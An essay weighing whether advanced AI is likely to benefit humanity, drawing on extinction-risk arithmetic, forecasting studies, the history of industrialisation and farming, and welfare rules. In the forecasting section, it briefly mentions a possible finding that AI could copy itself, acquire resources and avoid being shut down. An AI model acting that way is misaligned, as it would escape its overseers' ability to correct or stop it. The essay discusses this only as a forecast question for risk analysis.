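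To have even a 1% chance of lasting another million years, humanity must keep its average extinction risk below about 0.05% a century. At a constant risk of 10% a century, humanity would survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten. The gain is exactly one century whatever the constant risk is, because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century.

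The answer is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk adds 1,000 expected centuries. The view that the danger is temporary is called the time of perils hypothesis. *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast episode with Thorstad, covers it.

In an online discussion of Thorstad's work, David Mathers gives at least a 25% chance that the risk would drop below 1 in 100,000 a century once humanity had, for example, 60 colonies around different stars. But he thinks people may never settle other stars, because nobody on Earth would gain much from it. Distance would also protect people much better against an asteroid or a virus than against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably travel just as far.

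Even a small chance that the risk will fall can account for most of the expected gain from removing this century's risk. A 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true adds 10 centuries to that gain, which is only one century if the risk stays constant. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's conclusion and cites an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² people. With a number that large, almost any probability makes the stakes enormous. But Thorstad's point about population applies here, because a civilisation that could support 10⁵² people might choose to have far fewer.

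Thorstad's objections are less damaging to MacAskill's comparison between survival and flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries. A lower chance therefore reduces the gains from survival and from flourishing by the same proportion, and the 36-to-1 ratio doesn't change. But they also assume that a future in which humanity survives this century and dies out later is worth almost nothing compared with the best futures. If humanity probably has only nine centuries left, those centuries could contain most of the value people can realistically hope for, and how people live on Earth during them would matter far more than who gets the distant galaxies.

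## The view that nobody can foresee the outcome

Cowen denies an assumption behind all forecasts of cures, extinction or distant galaxies, that people can say something useful about a world that advanced AI has changed. He argues that nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term effects of a radical new technology. When the printing press arrived or the fossil fuel era began, people had little idea what would follow, and he thinks Yudkowsky, OpenAI's Sam Altman and everyone else are in the same position with AI.

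He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He includes extinction among these scenarios, so he declines to debate the arguments for doom on their own terms. He still supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" rather than wait. He has already ruled out stasis, so the only question left is whether we "at least get something for our trouble", and he thinks we will.

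Agnosticism alone doesn't support this conclusion. If nobody can foresee a world with or without AI, ignorance gives no reason to prefer either. Cowen prefers the world with AI because of the benefits he expects, but these lie in the medium and long term, which he says nobody can predict. He could reply that a broad claim, such as "more intelligence is useful", is safer than a detailed story. That seems right, but "something much more intelligent than us may be hard to control" is just as broad.

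### Does uncertainty mean safety?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he also thinks humanity will probably survive, but he objects to the inference. He considers three arguments Cowen might have had in mind.

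One argument is that things almost never kill humanity, so people should keep their estimate of the risk from AI very low unless they have strong evidence. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Since no starship has ever come before, the fact that none has killed humanity doesn't show that this one is safe.

Another argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander points out that the aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, and that anyone using this reasoning could make an attack look less likely by thinking of more motives. But that wouldn't make the aliens any less dangerous.

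The last mistake is to assume a danger is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander says doctors did this with the coronavirus when they told people there was no evidence that it spread between humans. Nobody had done the studies yet, so the lack of evidence meant very little.

These answers are convincing against anyone who thinks uncertainty makes extinction improbable. It's less clear that Cowen thinks so, because he never gives a probability. Alexander complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. The complaint is fair, because the gamble could easily be worth taking at 1% but not at 33%.

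Alexander doesn't answer Cowen's point about stasis. He quotes Cowen's claim that America designed its society to take the plunge, and jokes that America designed it to strangle innovation. Cowen's point still matters, because a 33% risk is terrible compared with lasting safety, but to judge AI we need to compare that risk with the risks of going without AI. The point doesn't show that people should build AI quickly, though, because a slower or more tightly regulated path would also depart from stasis.

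### Which past cases count?

Alexander uses history to estimate the risk in two ways. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and by his account wiped it out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Laplace's rule makes these figures slightly less extreme. No disasters in 100 inventions gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, and 12 extinctions in 12 cases gives 13/14, or about 93%. Giving the species 10% of the weight and the inventions 90% produces about 10%, which is also the AI researchers' median. The answer depends largely on the weights, and we can't work those out from either record.

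Neither reference class closely matches AI. AI differs from earlier inventions in ways that weaken the first comparison, and the comparison with human species has at least as many problems. Some early human species may have gradually evolved into the next instead of being wiped out by it, and Neanderthals interbred with modern humans. Also, no species designed its successor or could test it first.

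Alexander thinks arguing about base rates is as hard as arguing about AI in any other way. I think a stronger conclusion follows.

To choose between the two classes, a person has to decide which features of AI matter, such as whether it will pursue goals of its own or compete with people for resources. Cowen hoped to avoid these questions by being agnostic.

### Equal chances for unknown cases

Alexander also says that when we are totally uncertain about a yes-or-no question, we should answer 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure needs a specific argument for it. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words that mean nothing to us.

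The 50% rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose we know nothing about whether AI will cause extinction, make life better or leave it about the same. Giving each outcome a 50% chance makes a total of 150%. We could give each a third, but then the answer depends on how we divided the future into outcomes.

| How someone divides the future | Chance of the worst outcome, if all are equally likely |
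|---|---|
| Extinction or survival | 50% |
| Extinction, a better life or much the same life | 33% |
| Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes | 20% |
| A hundred scenarios, one of them extinction | 1% |

Someone who thinks extinction would be nine times as bad as survival with AI would be good should accept a risk of extinction below 10%. If they treat every scenario they list as equally likely, and extinction is one of them, they would accept the risk after listing a hundred scenarios (1%) but refuse it after listing five (20%), even though they knew no more about AI in one case than in the other.

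The faces of an ordinary die are equally likely to come up because they are physically alike. No similar symmetry makes extinction and survival equally likely. Alexander uses this kind of objection against the hundred scenarios, but it also applies to his own 50%.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness: having no good grounds to say whether an act's long-run consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. James Lenman raised it in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts can change who is born centuries later, so nobody can know more than a tiny part of what their acts cause.

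Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases, which she called simple cluelessness, are harmless. The bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will. Each story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and he can decide based on the effects he can foresee. Equal probabilities are much easier to defend here because the two sets of stories match.

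In complex cluelessness, people have real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, but no clear way to weigh them against each other. For example, a charity that saves lives in a poor country may also change the size of the country's population, which could help or harm later generations.

AI looks like a complex case. Speeding it up by a year would bring cures sooner and leave less time for safety research. It might keep a dictatorship from developing advanced AI first, or provoke that dictatorship into racing. These effects aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

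### Ranges of probability

Greaves discusses one response to complex cluelessness, which is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the evidence supports any risk of catastrophe from 1% to 30%, and that AI brings a gain of 1 if there is no catastrophe and a loss of 9 if there is. At a risk of *p*, the expected value is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected value |
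|---|---|
| 1% | +0.90 |
| 5% | +0.50 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | −2.00 |

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the expected value is positive, and a small extra benefit wouldn't change that. If AI also brought a guaranteed gain of 0.1, the expected value could still be anywhere from −1.9 to +1.0. This differs from an exact tie, which any extra benefit would break.

But people who are very unsure about the risk can still reach a verdict, depending on how they weigh catastrophe against the gain. The expected value is positive at every risk from 1% to 30% if catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times as bad as the gain is good, and negative throughout that range if it is more than 99 times as bad. Bostrom's calculation for people already alive sets a loss of 40 years of life against a gain of 1,360, so the expected value of AI is positive across the whole range.

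When the answer does stay open, people need a further rule to decide. Under a cautious rule, they judge each option by the worst expected value in its range, which here means rejecting AI because its worst value is −2. But a world without AI has its own unknown risks, and its worst expected value might be lower still. A more permissive rule allows either choice, so it gives a government little help in deciding.

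It's also hard to say where a range should end. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, it isn't obvious how anyone could justify a range of 1% to 30%. Widening the range to be safe makes it less useful, and a range from 0% to 100% gives no information.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) tries to base the lower and upper bounds of a probability on evidence. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show how much of the die is unknown.

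The same thing can happen with AI. One expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence that AI is 75% likely to be safe. Another may give 25% with almost no evidence, only because that little favours safety three to one. In Lohn's terms, the plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. He suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

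Adding these questions would improve most surveys and take little effort. But nobody can list every way AI's future could go, so the answers would still rest on judgement. A policymaker who sees a plausibility of 99.7% learns only that the expert can't rule out catastrophe.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

If the future of AI is so hard to foresee, we might expect well-informed people to disagree widely about it, and they do. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) studied why. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

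The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online. They held video calls in pairs, and each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

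| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has at least one of several severe effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
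| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but their final estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of about 170. Their estimates of the risk of severe effects over 1,000 years were close. These effects included extinction, a halving of the population, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10, some of which are much milder than existential catastrophe. We can't tell how much of the agreement on severe effects came from the longer period and how much from the broader question.

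The debate caused little of the change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had responded to AI. Another did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, so at least one participant used a reference class to revise a forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

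Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and noted that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn in future would be whether people they respected had changed their minds.

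An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. Four months of discussion barely moved specialists or superforecasters, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, also finds that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. That is encouraging because evidence can eventually settle a forecast, though it may take until 2100.

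The 2023 study gives Cowen some support. If informed people who understand each other can still differ 170-fold, none of them should be very sure of their own number. But the study's organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. Both groups saw a substantial risk over 1,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with treating catastrophe as one distant possibility among many. One sceptic said a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On that view, governments can decide to reduce the risk without knowing how large it is.

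### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Cowen's claim that nobody can predict the long run is partly a claim about how accurate past forecasts were, and there is little evidence about that. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for old forecasts to score, but many were too vague, and others depended on data that is no longer collected. People on both sides of the debate tend to pick a few famous successes or failures, which don't show how accurate forecasts are overall.

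The best direct test is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which analysed predictions from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

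Rosenberg and colleagues add that on some of these questions, experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. So it is too strong to say that no one can foresee such outcomes. But Tetlock's team chose things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance. AI might change quickly, and its long-run effect on humanity extends far beyond 25 years.

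We can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to trust about the long term either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions in the larger tournament, held in 2022, now have known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on those questions overall. Their scores therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' much lower estimate of the extinction risk from AI to the experts'.

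Forecasts of AI itself have also been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. It recommends using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would matter enormously. This is sensible advice about how to prepare for AI, but it doesn't address whether to build it.

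### Events nobody can list

Some of AI's most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". People who rely only on observed events tend to assume that the future can't be worse than the past, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

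They propose to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The teams then repeat the process with a new story. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

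In the simplest calculation, the expected loss over a period is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each. An estimate based only on past events will be zero for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If the underwriters give a story a 0.1% chance each year and a cost of $1 trillion, the estimate rises to $1 billion a year. The method can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

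Carpenter and colleagues go a little too far in thinking that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. A person can give a probability to "AI causes extinction in some way", as the survey respondents did, without listing the ways. The difficulty is that the person has very little to base the number on, and writing more stories helps only if the underwriters can judge them.

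The method also covers only harms, so by itself it can't show whether AI's net effect is positive. Each new story can add to the expected loss, while benefits nobody has imagined still count as zero. A second team could write equally detailed stories about benefits, but that might be harder. In Gutenberg's time, it would have been much easier to imagine a printed call to rebellion than the scientific revolution.

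## What earlier technologies did to human welfare

The optimists' historical argument assumes that major technologies have raised human welfare in the long run. Industrialisation has clearly done so by now. People in industrial countries eat better, live longer and lose far fewer of their children than people did in 1750. But British workers waited a long time for these gains, and economic historians still disagree about how long and why.

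### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, complained in 1845 that English factory owners were getting rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) largely agrees with him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages (what a worker's pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

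Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines made workers more productive, but using them required far more capital, including factories, railways and housing. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20% while wages stagnated. Capital owners invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. So the pause ended without a revolution, but only because income had first shifted to the people who invested it. When Allen ran the model without Britain's population boom, the pause disappeared, which suggests that machines alone didn't cause it.

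Other historians dispute Allen's figures. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) calculates that Allen's method gives 39% growth in output per worker, not 46%. The figure of 12% for wage growth comes from Charles Feinstein, and it rises to 18% with Allen's own price index. Gregory Clark found much larger wage gains, as did Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Estimate |
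|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Wages rose about a quarter as much as output or slightly more than output, depending on the series used. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage estimates, and Allen points out that wage growth still pauses when Clark's prices are used, though the pause is milder.

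Part of the disagreement is about how many days people worked. Most wage series start from a day's pay, so historians have to guess how many days people worked each year. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2018) avoids this by using payments to workers hired by the year. It attributes early growth to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. If a family earned more because it worked more days, its welfare probably rose by less than its income.

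### Who got the money?

Crafts's more important objection is about whose share of income fell as profits grew. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 49% in 1840, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 59%. Crafts compares wages with the prices of everything Britain produced, whereas Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper but food wasn't, so employers could pay out a steady share of their earnings in wages, yet those wages bought less than they would have if food had become cheaper too. Profits still grew enormously, but by Crafts's figures this was at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

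Infobae's *El apocalipsis del empleo a lo largo de la historia* (2026) blames politicians for the workers' troubles, since war and high tariffs on imported grain raised food prices. But Allen's model reproduces the pause in wage growth without either. The cause matters because, if it was bad policy, a country with better policy might avoid such a pause when it adopts new technology.

Whether workers gained also depends on what their wages are compared with. British population growth rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next 50 years. Crafts estimates that in earlier times, this much population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, they rose by about 12%. Workers in 1820 were therefore only a little better off than in 1770, but much better off than they would have been with the same population and no new machines. The second comparison overstates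 the benefit of industrialization if industrial jobs were one reason people had more children.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Spinning machines made thread cheap, which at first helped handloom weavers. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Someone who took up the trade at 20 in 1805, its best year, would have lost nearly three quarters of their pay by the age of 45.

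In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor thinks the wage databases are the wrong place to look for lessons. The data are patchy, and many of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about health, working hours, child labour and independence, which no wage series covers. She is right that these matter, but counting most of them would make the early decades look worse, so they are no reason to deny that there was a pause.

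Workers' gains seem to have come between about 1840 and 1860. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe conditions in 1830s Manchester as appalling and say prosperity became widely shared some time after 1850. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who accept that wages eventually caught up with productivity but note that this took longer than an average working lifetime by many estimates.

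Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* finds some comfort in this history, because technological progress has never reduced the overall demand for human labour in modern times. Between 1760 and 1860, employment in Britain rose from 4.5 million to 12 million. But early industrial technology spread very slowly. In 1830, all of Britain's steam engines produced about 165,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. Crafts finds that steam contributed most to productivity nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. He concludes that this period was not a case of rapid, labour-saving progress that badly hurt workers' share of income. If there has never been such a case, there is also no evidence of a society recovering from one.

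### Bargaining power

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology doesn't raise wages by itself, and that wages rise when new machines create new tasks for people and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. The cotton gin made American slaveowners richer but did not benefit the people they enslaved. According to City Journal, the book credits the growth of unions in the late nineteenth century as a key reason British wages rose after 1840.

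This explanation fits the timing poorly, because on Allen's figures real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most of the growth in unions. His model also produces the recovery without any change in bargaining power. Unions and voting rights may still have helped to keep wages rising, and they surely improved things that Allen doesn't measure, such as safety and hours.

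Paul Seabright, an economist who reviewed the book in the TLS (2023), raises a similar problem with its medieval history. Acemoglu and Johnson say that peasants stayed poor because a small elite took most of the extra output. But although the elites were there throughout, peasants' wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, when labour was scarce, and fell again more than a century later as the population recovered.

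In his review of *Power and Progress*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that China's garment workers used descendants of the machines that supposedly impoverished the British, yet their wages soared. Incomes in Bangladesh, which also depends heavily on clothing factories, have tripled since 1990. Smith also criticises the book for listing artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought "nothing like shared prosperity", on the grounds that the same chemistry led to poison gas. By common estimates, fertiliser feeds about half of humanity.

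The fertiliser example is indefensible. The Chinese example is good evidence that automating textiles doesn't have to hold wages down, but it also fits Acemoglu and Johnson's broader claim that the same machines can have very different results in different societies. China could also buy machines that others had spent two centuries improving and sell the clothes to countries that were already rich. The first countries to adopt advanced AI will have nobody to copy, so in that respect Britain is the closer precedent.

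If Acemoglu and Johnson are even partly right, industrialisation is weaker evidence that AI will benefit people than it seems. Industrialisation turned out well partly because people won the vote, legalised unions and built welfare states. Workers today start with all of these, which is an advantage over workers in 1780. But British workers were able to win them partly because factories couldn't run without their labour.

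### Farming, and how long a loss can last

Workers took a few generations to benefit from the industrial revolution, and early farmers' descendants may have taken a few hundred to benefit from agriculture. In a 1987 essay, Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", based largely on evidence from skeletons. He reported that the average man in Greece and Turkey was about 5 feet 9 inches tall at the end of the last ice age and 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who took up intensive maize farming around 1150 had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects than their predecessors, a sign of childhood malnutrition, and four times as much bone damage of a kind linked to anaemia.

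Height depends on genes as well as food, and many of Europe's first farmers were migrants with different ancestors from the hunters they replaced. Marciniak and colleagues (2022, *PNAS*) therefore studied 167 ancient Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. After they allowed for genes that affect height, they found that early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. When they also allowed for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to about 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance.

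Damaged bones are also hard to interpret. Someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves a clean skeleton, while someone who survives it for years may leave a scarred one, so more scars could mean that people were better at surviving disease. This problem, which anthropologists call the osteological paradox, weakens the evidence from bone damage more than the evidence from height. In many places, early farmers were probably less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, but nobody can say by how much.

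Farming also made possible nearly everything that came later, since cities, writing and laboratories all depend on some people growing food for others. If that counts in its favour, farming was an enormous success, though on the earlier estimate of 10,000 bad years, it took about 400 generations to improve people's lives.

Such a verdict gives someone deciding whether to adopt a technology hardly any information. Suppose farming made each of those 400 generations worse off by 1 unit and every later generation better off by 10. The gains would offset the losses after another 40 generations. If the bad period had lasted 4,000 generations, it would take another 400. Gains that continue forever at this rate will eventually outweigh any finite loss, so "net positive in the long run" is true of almost any technology that ends well, however bad the period before the gains.

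A sensible limit on how long losses last before the gains arrive might be one long lifetime, or about three generations. Within that time, some of the people who bear the loss live to see the gain, and their government can still compensate them or change course. Engels' pause falls roughly within this limit, though many workers died before it ended. The losses from farming lasted more than a hundred times as long as the limit.

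People who care equally about all generations will think this limit arbitrary, but even they should discount a gain that may never arrive. If a civilisation has a 10% chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. If a technology's benefits would arrive only after that long, they would have to be enormous to justify even a modest loss now.

### Bets that haven't settled

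Nobody can say yet whether nuclear weapons will have helped or harmed humanity overall. No country has used one in war since August 1945, and many people credit them with preventing a third world war. If they did, they may have saved tens of millions of lives. But a large nuclear war could still happen, and it could kill far more people than that.

The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence of how likely one is. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, there would have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 93%. Both rates are consistent with what happened, but over the next 100 years the higher one implies a 63% chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10%.

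Close calls offer some further evidence. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. The bomb's designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to stay inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

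Fossil fuels brought benefits first and much of the harm later, the reverse of farming. Coal powered the growth that finally raised British wages, but the carbon dioxide from burning it will warm the planet for centuries. An economist who assessed coal in 1900 would have missed most of the harm. It is too early to cite fossil fuels or nuclear weapons as proof that technology works out well, because their full effects are not yet known.

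### What survivors can't see

The usual list of great inventions is also a biased sample, because people tend to list the technologies they kept. It rarely includes leaded petrol, asbestos or ozone-destroying refrigerants, which people used worldwide until governments banned or restricted them. Adding these would make technology's record look worse, though it would also support the optimists' belief that societies can correct their mistakes.

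The historical record also cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this problem the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name, which was mostly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that intelligent life survives only one time in ten. About 500 planets would escape it, and about 50 of the others would still have historians. Only 9% of those 550 planets would have a catastrophe in their records, so historians who took that figure as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no surviving record would show one, however high the risk.

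We could only observe a history in which humanity survived its inventions, but Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that this doesn't bias our estimates of their danger in the way it seems to. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they all meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. Humanity was likewise more likely to survive if its inventions were safe, so its survival is some evidence that they were.

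Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that the prisoner knows he existed before the shots, whereas we might never have existed if things had gone differently. This is a fair point about asteroids that struck before humans evolved, but it is much weaker for technology, because people already existed when each invention appeared. Lesser disasters also leave many survivors who remember them. If inventions had often come close to killing everyone, we should remember several that killed a third of humanity, but even the Second World War killed only about 3%. The critics seem to have the better argument, so a clean record is some evidence that the risk is low.

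Humanity's survival of past inventions is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Scott Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 37% (0.99^100).

| Risk of extinction from each invention | Chance that 100 inventions cause none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
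| 5% | 0.6% |

If survival counts as evidence, it is strong evidence against a risk of 5% per invention. It hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, because survival is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower risk. If the shadow removes this evidence entirely, survival can't rule out the 5% risk either. The philosophical dispute therefore matters much more to someone who thinks inventions are very dangerous than to someone worried about a risk of 1%.

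The table also makes the optimists' case look stronger than it is, because it gives all hundred inventions equal weight. Pottery and spectacles could not have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is no evidence about a technology that might. Perhaps only nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and one or two others belong in the comparison. Even if three such technologies had each carried a 30% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving all three.

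## Whether gains to some can outweigh losses to others

The power loom gave millions of people cheaper cloth, but most handloom weavers lost their livelihoods because of it. Anyone who calls it a benefit overall needs a rule for weighing some people's gains against others' losses. AI raises the same problem even if it never kills anyone. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, and the verdict can depend on which one we choose.

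### Four rules

The strictest test is the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It's hard to object to a change that passes, but almost no major technology would, since even one weaver ruined by the power loom means that the loom fails the test.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a much weaker test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The main objection is that the winners don't have to pay this compensation, so a change that enriches mill owners can pass even if it leaves weavers starving.

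Kaldor thought economists should leave it to governments to decide whether to compensate the losers. Hicks hoped that people who lost from one change would gain from others, so that nearly everyone would be better off in time. This hope is reasonable for a long series of small, unrelated changes, but much less so if AI is one enormous change or if the same people lose every time.

Utilitarians add up welfare instead of money. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a common simplification is to measure welfare by the logarithm of income, which means that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of welfare. Prioritarians go further and give the same gain in welfare more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off.

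To compare the rules, imagine 100 people who each have an income of 1. AI raises ten of their incomes to 10 and cuts the other ninety by 20%, to 0.8. Total income rises from 100 to 172. The sum of the logarithms of their incomes starts at zero and rises by about 3 (10 × ln 10 + 90 × ln 0.8 ≈ 23.0 − 20.1). If the ninety lose 25% instead, total income still rises to 167.5, but the sum of logarithms falls by about 3.

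| Rule | Ninety lose 20% | Ninety lose 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Fails | Fails |
| Kaldor-Hicks (change in total income) | Passes (+72) | Passes (+67.5) |
| Sum of logarithms | Passes (+2.9) | Fails (−2.9) |
| Extra weight for the worse off | Fails (−13.5) | Fails (−21) |

The last row replaces the logarithm with 1 − 1/income, so an extra dollar counts a quarter as much for someone with twice the income, rather than half as much as with the logarithm. The sum of logarithms turns negative if the ninety lose more than about 22.6%, but the threshold is only about 9% for the sum in the last row.

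Whether the winners compensate the losers matters more than which rule is used. In the worse case, the winners gain 90 and the losers lose 22.5, so full compensation would cost a quarter of the gains. Each winner would still have an income of 7.75, and the change would pass all four tests. Transferring less than 3% of the gains would bring the sum of logarithms back to zero.

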